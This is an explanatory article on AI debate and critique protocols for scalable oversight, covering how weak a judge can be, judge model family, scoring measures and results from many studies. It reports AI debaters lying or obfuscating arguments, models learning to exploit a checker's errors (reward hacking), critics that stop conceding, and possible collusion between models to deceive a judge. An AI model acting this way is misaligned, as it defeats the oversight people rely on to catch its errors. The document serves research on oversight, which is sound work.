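# Choosing the judge in AI debate and critique: how capable it should be, and from which model family

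## How debate and critique protocols use a judge

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue about an answer, and a judge, either a person or another model, reads the argument and gives a verdict. In critique protocols, one model proposes an answer and a second model assesses or attacks it before the judge decides. Both are part of research on scalable oversight, which studies how a supervisor can oversee a system that is better at the task than the supervisor is. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) first proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Experimenters have since varied who argues, who judges and what the judge reads.

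### Why there has to be a judge

Debate is unnecessary when an answer key exists, because a program can compare the answer with the key. Without a key, people can often still recognise good work that they could not do themselves. For example, hardly anyone could steer an oddly built robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for harder tasks, where a person cannot tell whether the finished answer is good, perhaps because its flaw is too subtle. A second model could point out the flaw, but that criticism may be just as hard to assess. The first model therefore needs a chance to reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a statement the judge can check.

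The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Its example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge now leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion flips with each line, but the judge only has to weigh the one point on which the debaters still disagree, without comparing every possible destination.

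Debate might let a judge with limited computing power settle questions it could not answer alone. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the false part, and after about a hundred rounds they have narrowed a range of 2<sup>100</sup> numbers to a single one. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality. More generally, a judge limited to polynomial time can directly check answers to problems in the complexity class NP, but with two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be much larger.

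Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and treat the central claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. They also expect that debate does not work below some threshold of judging ability, and leave open whether people are above it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a further obstacle, the obfuscated argument, in which the dishonest debater builds a case whose error the opponent can only guess at, and so the opponent cannot show the judge a single fault to check. Bob can always find the false half in the prime-counting game, but he may not be able to find the error in an ordinary argument.

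### One question under five protocols

One question with a tempting wrong answer is how many zeros there are at the end of 100!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The options are 20 and 24, and the right answer is 24. Each final zero needs a factor of 5. The twenty multiples of 5 up to 100 contribute at least one each, and 25, 50, 75 and 100 each contribute a second. Overlooking those four extra factors gives 20.

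In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the two options and gets no help. Any protocol has to beat this baseline, since a judge who already knows about the second factor gains nothing from a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses "direct QA" in a different sense, to mean that a model solves the problem from scratch, and uses the score to measure how hard the task is.

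In consultancy, a single expert argues to the judge for one answer, with nobody to oppose it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used this as a baseline and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The judge sees the question, both options and the consultant's case, and may ask questions. Suppose the question is how many zeros 100! ends in, and the consultant is assigned the wrong answer, 20. The consultant can argue briefly and plausibly that each multiple of 5 brings one zero and that there are twenty of them. A judge who happens to ask about 25, which brings two zeros, will find the error. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its output, in which nobody argues the other side either.

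Consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is forced to defend an answer it would not have given. Open consultancy lets the consultant pick its side. The judge sees the same kind of material, but from an adviser that is usually right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the consultant chose correctly on 84% of the text-only questions that came without a source document. A judge that always believed the consultant would therefore score 84% on those questions while catching none of its errors.

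In two-sided debate, each answer has its own debater, and the judge sees the question, both answers and a transcript in which each side has replied to the other. The debater for 24 only has to point out that 25 is 5 × 5 and so counts twice, and the debater for 20 has no good reply. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates ran for three rounds by default, and the judge read the arguments but not the private reasoning the debaters wrote beforehand. They also tried open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it believes and the other has to oppose it.

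In proposer-critic debate, the proposer works out its own answer, which might be 20, 24 or something else, and argues for it. The critic responds, and the judge sees the question, the answer with its supporting argument, and the criticism. The judge then decides whether that answer is right or wrong instead of choosing between two options, so refuting it doesn't establish another answer. The critic's instructions also matter. In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic may agree with the proposer, so its agreement gives the judge information. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a critic whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the proposer failed to win. If six of eight votes accepted the answer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Such a critic loses reward by conceding, and late in training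 it rarely conceded, even under a prompt that told it to confirm correct solutions.

### Capability and kinship

Anyone setting up a debate or critique protocol must decide how capable the judge should be and how closely related it should be to the debaters.

The judge can be less capable than the debaters, equally capable, or more capable. Debate was invented for the first case, where people oversee systems more capable than themselves, or last year's trusted model oversees this year's. Using an equally capable judge tests whether a model can improve on its own answers by arguing with itself. A more capable judge could often answer the question without help, so using one is more a way to make use of cheap debaters than a form of oversight.

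The capability gap is the difference in skill at the task between the debaters and the judge, and researchers measure it in different ways. Elasky and colleagues compared solving rates on the same problems. The debater solved 67.7% and the judge 59.0% in one of their pairs, and 62.5% and 12.5% in another, so the term "weaker judge" covers both small and large gaps. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead used general benchmark rankings to place their debater, Claude Opus 4.5, above judges that ranged from GPT-5.2 down to small open models. Rankings reflect more abilities, including persuasion, but they do not measure the size of the gap on the specific questions being judged.

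Some experiments give the debaters more information than the judge instead of greater ability. Irving and colleagues had no models that were more capable than people, so they suggested hiding material from the judge as a substitute. Michael and colleagues did this with short stories. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only the arguments and brief verified quotations. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. This design controls what the judge knows, because nobody can guess the plot of an unfamiliar story, but debate helps partly by supplying the missing evidence. A judge who can see the whole problem and still can't solve it needs a different kind of help. Carro and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that debate has not consistently beaten direct answering when no text is hidden from the judge. Results from hidden-text experiments are therefore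 weak support for choosing a judge that will see the whole problem.

The judge can be the same model as the debaters, a different model from the same family, or a model from a different family. A closely related judge may share the debaters' blind spots and accept their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced CAPA, a measure of how much two models agree, including on errors, beyond what their accuracies predict.

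A family is roughly a set of models that share a developer and a base model or training lineage, but studies define it differently. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as two families, although the same company makes both. They also separated base models, trained only on raw text, from post-trained versions that have learned to follow instructions, so a base Llama 3 model checking a post-trained Llama 3 model counts as a cross-family check. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used the term more loosely, treating two generations of Gemini as one family. Before relying on a "cross-family" result, one therefore has to check whether it involved another developer or only another release.

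The debate experiments also tend not to vary the judge's capability and model family separately. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairs, the debater and judge come from the same developer, for instance Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and the 2026 training experiment used a Gemini judge with a Gemini debater. We can learn something about weaker judges from these studies, but not whether an equally weak judge from another developer would have done better.

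### Scoring a judge

Suppose a judge has read 100 proposed answers, of which 60 are in fact right, and has accepted 70 of them.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from the four inner cells: right answers accepted (TP, 54), wrong answers accepted (FP, 16), right answers rejected (FN, 6) and wrong answers rejected (TN, 24).

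| Measure | Formula | This judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all answers | 78% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 77% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 40% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 10% |
| Macro-F1 | mean of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.76 |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 0.53 |

This judge is 78% accurate but accepts two in every five wrong answers. Macro-F1 partly reflects this weakness because it averages, with equal weight, a score for spotting right answers (0.83 here) and a score for spotting wrong ones (0.69). Elasky and colleagues preferred it to accuracy because consultancy pushes judges towards agreeing with the proposer, and a judge can score well on accuracy by defaulting to one verdict. A judge who accepted all 100 answers would still have 60% accuracy, but a macro-F1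 of only 0.38.

MCC is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and negative for one that is systematically wrong. Kenton and colleagues (2026) track MCC during training and treat a fall as the sign that the model has begun to exploit its judge. Lu and colleagues use verifier gain, which is precision minus the share of all answers that were right. For this judge, verifier gain is 17 points.

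Most of these numbers depend on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on the judge. If 90 out of 100 answers are right, the same judge with the same two error rates sees its accuracy rise to 87% and its MCC fall to 0.42. Only the false positive and false negative rates do not change, so they are the figures to compare when two studies used questions of different difficulty.

### Why accepted errors cost more in training

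A wrong verdict affects only one decision if the judge just reads finished transcripts, but in reinforcement learning the verdict becomes a reward, and the model shifts towards whatever earned it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that such training maximises the probability that the checker accepts an answer, so it treats a wrong answer that passes the same as a correct one. With the judge above, 16 of the 70 rewarded answers would be wrong, and training would reinforce them. Rejecting 6 right answers does less harm, because the other 54 are still rewarded.

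When a checker's errors fall at random, it makes only a modest difference whether it rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write code and deliberately corrupted its test results. They varied the kind of error but kept the share of correct answers accepted 30 percentage points above the share of wrong answers accepted. When the checker rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, the trained model solved 16.0% of problems. When it accepted 70% of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones, the model solved 14.6%. The model solved 20.8% when trained on uncorrupted results, and about 12.8% before training.

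A checker's errors do much more harm when the model can learn what triggers them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that whether the model can learn the trigger matters more than how often the checker errs. In a controlled arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, accuracy fell to 0.6% with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the keyword "python", compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Model judges are vulnerable to this problem because they tend to err by accepting wrong answers, though the survey also lists a reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones.

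This evidence comes mostly from training a single model against a checker, without an opponent. In a debate where the critic gains what the proposer loses, the judge also rewards the critic for a bad objection whenever it rejects a correct answer. Someone who trains both sides therefore has to monitor the judge's false negative rate too.

One last measure describes the result of training and not the judge. Performance gap recovered gives the part of the distance between a baseline and a ceiling that a method has closed:

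$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) defined performance gap recovered for strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels and become more accurate than that supervisor. The baseline is the weak supervisor's performance, and the ceiling is the performance of the strong model when trained on true labels. A value of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matches the ceiling.

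The share of the accuracy gap that debate recovers depends on the baseline, so the baseline needs checking every time. In the 2026 training experiment of Kenton and colleagues, accuracy reached 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with training against the same judge without a critic, and 77.3% with training on true answers. Debate thus recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the last two figures, or 45%. Burns and colleagues would instead use the judge's own accuracy at solving the problems, 66.7%, as the baseline, which raises the share recovered to about 76%.

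## How much weaker than the debaters the judge can be

Testing how weak a judge can be requires questions with known answers and a judge that does worse on them than the debaters. Experimenters can create this gap by hiding information from the judge that the debaters can read, using a smaller or older model as the judge, or limiting how much a capable judge can reason before its verdict.

### Measuring the gap

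The most direct measure of the gap between judge and debaters is the solo solve rate, the share of questions each model gets right without help, but it can't distinguish between judges that are all guessing. A judge's confidence in its unaided answer is also worth recording. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges that began with less confidence gained more from debate.

Another measure, besides benchmark rank, is the Elo rating, which comes from chess and summarises the results of many contests between pairs of players. A player's expected score against an opponent depends only on the difference between their ratings:

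$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{player}})/400}}$$

If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. A deficit of 200 points gives 24%, and one of 100 points gives 36%. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' replies, a 400-point deficit means that voters would prefer the weaker model's reply about one time in eleven. The weaker model could still judge more than 9% of debates correctly, because judging an argument is a different task from writing a better reply than the model that made it, and may be much easier.

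### Why a hidden text is a poor substitute for a capability gap

Suppose a judge who hasn't read a story must decide whether its captain knew about the stowaway. The judge can't tell alone, but a verified quotation in which the captain leaves food in the hold may settle the question. The judge can understand the quotation and only needs someone to supply it.

Suppose the question is whether a proof is valid, and the judge can read every line. One debater objects that the fourth line divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the other replies that it can never be zero. This exchange draws the judge's attention to the line it needs to check, but the judge can't tell which debater is right unless it can follow the algebra.

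Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call information asymmetry "a poor proxy for capability asymmetry". They argue that even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a lie that is more sophisticated than its own reasoning. Kenton and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that oversight experiments should include gaps in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, because future AI systems will probably exceed people in these areas.

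The two designs also compare debate with very different baselines. With the text hidden, the unaided judge is close to guessing, so almost any relevant evidence will raise its score. If the judge sees the whole question, debate has to improve on whatever the judge can work out alone, and a persuasive argument for the wrong answer can lower the judge's score below its unaided level.

### Early experiments with hidden stories

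In the first experiments of this sort, people wrote one-turn and later two-turn debates about stories in QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on long texts. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to the 2024 literature review by Kenton and colleagues.

Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with practised human debaters. Michael recalls in *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) that they hired half of New York University's debate team. The debates were about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judge, who can't see the story, plays the non-expert, and someone who has read it plays the expert. Debate works to the extent that it brings the non-expert up to the expert's level. Judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. They were also better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often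 they were right.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes in its summary of the experiment that many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote that evidence, which explains part of the ten-point difference. This remedy depends on the debaters' skill, and debate no longer helped when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

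Michael and colleagues noted that their judges began with no strong opinion about the story, so the experiment did not test whether debate can change the mind of someone already committed to an answer. They thought debate might work differently on harder questions, questions that require much more specialist knowledge, and politically charged questions. They also acknowledged that on some questions both sides' best arguments might be too complex for the judge, which would produce a stalemate.

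Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found the benefit with copies of GPT-4-Turbo as debaters. They took difficult questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY and paired each right answer with the most tempting wrong one. For each turn, the model wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds. Transcripts were limited to 900 words in both debate and consultancy, so that judges in one condition would not read more than judges in the other. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only those.

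| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judge's unaided accuracy of 48% is no better than guessing between two options. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 62% of the gap between guessing and that score. Human judges came closer to the accuracy of people who had read the story. Annotators with the text scored 89% on the difficult part of QuALITY, although Khan and colleagues expected readers to do somewhat better on the questions they selected, which were more carefully filtered.

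The model judges were weaker than the debaters only in that they had not read the story, though these numbers are often taken as evidence that weak judges can supervise strong debaters. Khan and colleagues describe the judges as otherwise as capable as the debaters, and list this as a limitation of the work. In a further test, they had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same debates as GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate however persuasive the debaters were, because it was better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A less able judge is therefore less accurate even when it only has to weigh verified quotations.

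The verification tool is important because, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, the debater with the wrong answer could otherwise invent a different plot, and a judge who hadn't read the story couldn't tell. When they reviewed the mistakes human judges made with the tool in place, the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, usually a poor choice of quotations, rather than a failure by the judge.

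The comparison with consultancy somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. According to Michael, the model judge in this study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If so, an accuracy of 54% means that it accepted roughly 94% of the right answers and 86% of the wrong ones. Almost any protocol that made such a judge hesitate would have looked good compared with consultancy. Debate's gain of 28 points over the unaided judge does not have this problem, and it is large. It measures how well debate gives a competent reader the missing evidence.

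### Weaker models as judges

In a large set of experiments in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested both hidden texts and weaker judges. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater, and the judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each and reduced every question to a choice between two answers.

| What the judge could see | Tasks | Debate compared with the judge's unaided answer |
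|---|---|---|
| The question, but not the source text | QuALITY; BoolQ (questions on short articles); GPQA (graduate-level science) with an article that explains the answer | Better |
| Everything the debaters saw | MMLU (college subjects); TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions); PrOntoQA (logic puzzles); GSM8K (school mathematics); GPQA without the article | Mixed |
| Everything, including images | MMMU (college questions with pictures) | Mixed |

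On text-only tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave judges that were weaker than the debaters "but not too weak" a small advantage or none. The picture task did not test weaker judges, because the only judge that could process images, Gemini Pro 1.5, was also the debater. Even on tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, the judge performed worse with debate than when it could read the article itself.

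The "mixed" results are weaker evidence against debate than they may appear. With 128 questions in a task, an accuracy of around 70% has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a real gain of three or four points on a single task. But a gain as large as the one in the story experiments would have been obvious, and it did not appear. Michael, who has worked on debate for years and wants it to succeed, described the outcome on these tasks as a lack of positive results and called it "a little bit disappointing".

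Debate beat consultancy, an easy baseline, on all nine tasks. Kenton and colleagues ran a more informative test in which the models chose their side. In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the model's choice was right, but were much better at spotting a wrong choice. A weak judge may therefore gain little overall accuracy from debate and still accept fewer of the strong model's mistakes, which are the errors an overseer most wants to catch.

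They also varied the debaters and found that stronger ones made the judges more accurate, including a weaker judge, although the effect was smaller than in the story experiments. This counts against the idea that a wide gap is harmful in itself, since stronger debaters widen the gap between debater and judge. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, however, widening the gap by using a weaker judge lowered accuracy.

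Some of the weakness may come from how developers train models. Kenton and colleagues suggest that ordinary training teaches a model to answer questions directly but gives it little practice at weighing opposing arguments, so models trained to judge might do better. Michael also thought that models were not yet very good at judging or debating, and that improving them would take a lot of human feedback. All the models in these early experiments are now several generations old. The pattern may not hold for current models, and we can't use a model's size or place in a developer's 2024 range to work out which models are usable judges today.

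### Judge skill as a function of general ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to find a formula relating ability to oversight. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. In their debate game, the judge is the overseer, the debaters are its opponents, and the judge wins by picking the right answer. They had many models play both roles, recorded how often each judge beat each debater, and fitted separate Elo ratings for each model's skill as a judge and as a debater.

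They then related each of these ratings to the model's general Elo rating, for which they used Chatbot Arena scores. If $g$ is the general rating, they expect skill at a particular game to follow a line with a flat stretch at each end:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A model with a general rating below $g_1$ can't do the task, and small improvements in general ability make no difference. A judge in this range can't follow the arguments well enough to use them. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general rating adds $\alpha$ points of skill at the game. Above $g_2$, the model plays as well as the game allows. The lower limit on a debate judge's general rating would be somewhere near $g_1$, and it would be different for each kind of question.

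Engels and colleagues saw the full three-part shape in a simple counting game used to test the formula. Their debate results are more limited. On TruthfulQA, judging skill rose with general ability, while debating skill stayed about the same. They found much the same on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, but on BoolQ both skills stayed mostly flat. The lower plateau for debate judges is therefore a plausible prediction, but its location hasn't been measured.

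The flat line for debaters makes sense, because a stronger liar also faces a stronger opponent. If debating skill really does not vary with general ability, the judge's chance of success depends on its own ability and hardly at all on how far ahead the debaters are. Two judges of equal ability would do equally well, even if one were 100 points below its debaters and the other 400. This fits the earlier finding that better debaters did not make judging harder. The result assumes that both debaters really try to defeat each other. Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for regardless of whether they are true.

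When the judge is 400 Elo points behind the system it oversees in general capability, the fitted model gives it a 51.7% chance of success in debate. This is barely better than the 50% it would get by guessing, because the game follows the design of Kenton and colleagues and has two possible answers. The Elo formula gives a much lower figure, 9%, but that would apply only if the judge were also 400 points behind in the debate game itself. The success rate falls further when the overseen system is stronger still.

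### What a chain of overseers adds

The 51.7% figure already allows for intermediate overseers. A developer could have a weak model oversee a slightly stronger one, treat the stronger model as trusted if the oversight succeeds, and then have it oversee the next. A 400-point gap can be split this way into two gaps of 200 or four of 100. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step and find the number of steps that gives the highest product.

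Shorter steps are easier, but each one adds a chance to fail, so whether more steps help depends on the game. The table applies their formula to a 400-point general gap in three imaginary games. In the "even game", both sides' skill rises one point for every point of general rating, and neither role has an advantage. In the "overseer's game", skill rises at the same rate, but the rules favour the overseer enough that the first overseer starts level with the final opponent. In the "flat game", the first overseer also starts level with the final opponent, but only the overseer's skill rises with general rating.

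| Steps | Even game | Overseer's game | Flat game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 38% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 21% |

In the even game, each of two 200-Elo-point steps has a 24% chance of success, so the chance of succeeding at both is only 6%. A chain helps only in the overseer's game, because the first overseer faces an opponent that is noticeably easier to beat than the final one. Adding one intermediate model there raises the chance of success by eight percentage points, but extending the chain to four steps loses most of that gain.

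Debate is most like the flat game. If a modest debater is as hard to judge as a brilliant one, a chain of intermediate judges has no easier first step, and each further step only adds risk. A developer with a trusted judge would do better to use it directly on the strongest debaters. The fitted line for debaters is only approximately flat, so a chain might help slightly in some cases, but these results give little reason to expect that it will make up for a judge that is too weak.

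### Weak judges with cooperative advisers

Jiang and colleagues tested much weaker judges on much harder questions. The questions came from GPQA, a larger graduate-level set called SuperGPQA, and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, which is meant to be at the limit of what AI systems can answer. Two models, called consultants, first answered every question independently. The consultants were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The experiment kept only the 620 questions that exactly one of the two consultants answered correctly. The main judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, could solve 11% to 26% of these questions on their own.

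In debate, each consultant defended its original answer for up to five turns. In the alternative, which the paper calls disagreement resolution, the consultants shared the goal of finding the right answer. At each turn they identified the point their disagreement depended on, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stopped when they agreed, and the judge then read the transcript and gave the verdict. The results below are averaged over both pairs, both judges and all three sets of questions.

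| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads a separate case from each consultant | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accept the more accurate consultant's answer | 64.6% |

The judge was more than twice as accurate with debate as it was alone, mostly because it had fewer answers to choose from. Alone, it had to pick from all the options. With the transcript, it chose between two answers, one of which was always right, so guessing would score 50%. On average, then, the debates didn't help these judges decide which consultant to believe. They did better when each consultant made a separate case without replying to the other.

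Collaborative resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but the judge contributed little to that result. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore mainly measures how often two models reach the right answer by talking to each other, and a judge that approved everything would have scored about the same. The advantage over debate was 21.3 points when the pair was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, but 4.3 points when it was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

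Such a judge offers no protection when the consultants agree on a wrong answer. This happened often when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The two judges scored 38.6% and 37.5% after collaborative resolution, compared with 58.0% and 56.8% when they read separate cases from the same two models. The discussion had removed the disagreement that might have alerted the judges.

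Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they say that both protocols are vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. This assumption is reasonable for someone who wants better answers from models they already trust. But if the purpose is to oversee a model that might be deceptive, the assumption removes the main reason for having a judge. A dishonest consultant could persuade an honest one to agree with it, and the judge would accept their shared answer.

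One study tested whether the judge's ability mattered by adding GPT-4 as a stronger judge and sorting the judges into three tiers. With the weakest judges, collaborative resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate. With the two stronger tiers, it scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. The paper suggests that an able judge can learn from watching two models attack each other's arguments, while a weak judge finds it easier to check a conclusion that both models have accepted.

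The direction is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited to the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 pair. Judges were also grouped into tiers by their unaided scores within each set of questions, and those scores can be very close. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 24.6% and Gemma-3-4B scored 26.2%, a difference of two questions out of 126. The tiers are therefore not a sound basis for choosing a protocol for a particular judge.

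A comparison of the two small judges on GPQA is more instructive.

| Consultants | Judge | Judge alone | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | 24.6% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma-3-4B | 26.2% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | GPT-4o-mini | 22.8% | 69.2% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Gemma-3-4B | 22.8% | 46.8% |

GPQA questions have four options, so both judges were guessing when they worked alone. With debate, GPT-4o-mini could often tell which debater was right, but Gemma-3-4B could not. With the second pair of consultants, two judges with identical solo solve rates scored 22 points apart. Solving a problem and judging an argument about it are evidently different enough that a solo score at the level of guessing does not rule a judge out. However, GPT-4o-mini did not judge hard questions reliably in general. On Humanity's Last Exam,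 it scored 34.7% and 32.6% after debate, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

### Where the lower limit lies

Irving and colleagues expected debate to stop working below some level of judging ability. The clearest sign of such a limit comes from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which used questions in code, logic and mathematics with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a threshold of capability. The judge was above it in three pairs: Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 judging the 122-billion-parameter version.

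All three judges come from the same model family as their debaters, one release older or one size smaller, and all are far more capable than the judges used in 2024. The result supports using a judge moderately weaker than the debaters on demanding technical questions, but not a tiny model chosen because it is cheap. The threshold is for debate to beat consultancy, so a judge that meets it may still do no better with a debate than alone. Elasky and colleagues also tie success to whether the critic can classify answers better than the judge, so a capable judge is not enough.

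The evidence from Engels and colleagues suggests that the judge's own level matters more than its distance from the debaters, and the level required rises with the difficulty of the questions. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was a useful judge of debates on GPQA but a harmful one on Humanity's Last Exam. The protocol can also slightly change how weak the judge can be. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, an extra turn of rebuttal partly made up for a weakened judge. The results in this section don't support a general rule such as "no more than 400 points below the debaters".

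A judge is too weak for a task if it can't check the claims that decide the debates. A developer can't tell this from the judge's leaderboard position or its score with hidden stories, but can find out by giving it debates on questions with known answers. These questions need to be of the same kind and difficulty as the task's, because good results on easier questions wouldn't show that the judge is safe to use on harder ones. If the judge's verdicts are no better than random guessing between the two answers, or no better than the choices it makes without the debate, the debate isn't helping it.

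## Whether the critic knows more than the judge

When the judge can read the whole problem, a critic can help only if it points out something the judge would have missed and the judge recognises that the criticism is right. This can work because confirming a fault is often easier than finding one.

### Early studies of model-written critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. When a writer had made a summary misleading on purpose, people with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. But the models seemed to recognise some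 flaws that they did not mention, and the gap between what they recognised and what they mentioned did not clearly shrink in larger models.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in model-written programs and recorded each one, so raters could tell whether a critique had caught it. The trained critic caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who spent about fifty minutes on each program, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

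Both studies measured whether people found more flaws. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues instead examined whether a weaker model gives better verdicts after reading a stronger model's criticism.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation, then has to apply the same transformation to a new grid and get every cell right.

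The proposer writes a solution, and the critic commits to agreeing or disagreeing with it. Each then makes two speeches, and both write at the same time in each round. The main baseline is open consultancy, which has no critic. Two shorter formats leave out the speeches, so the judge sees only the solution, or the solution and the critic's opening. With few exceptions, the judge assessed the same solutions in all four formats, so its scores differ between formats because of what else it read.

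| Debater / judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
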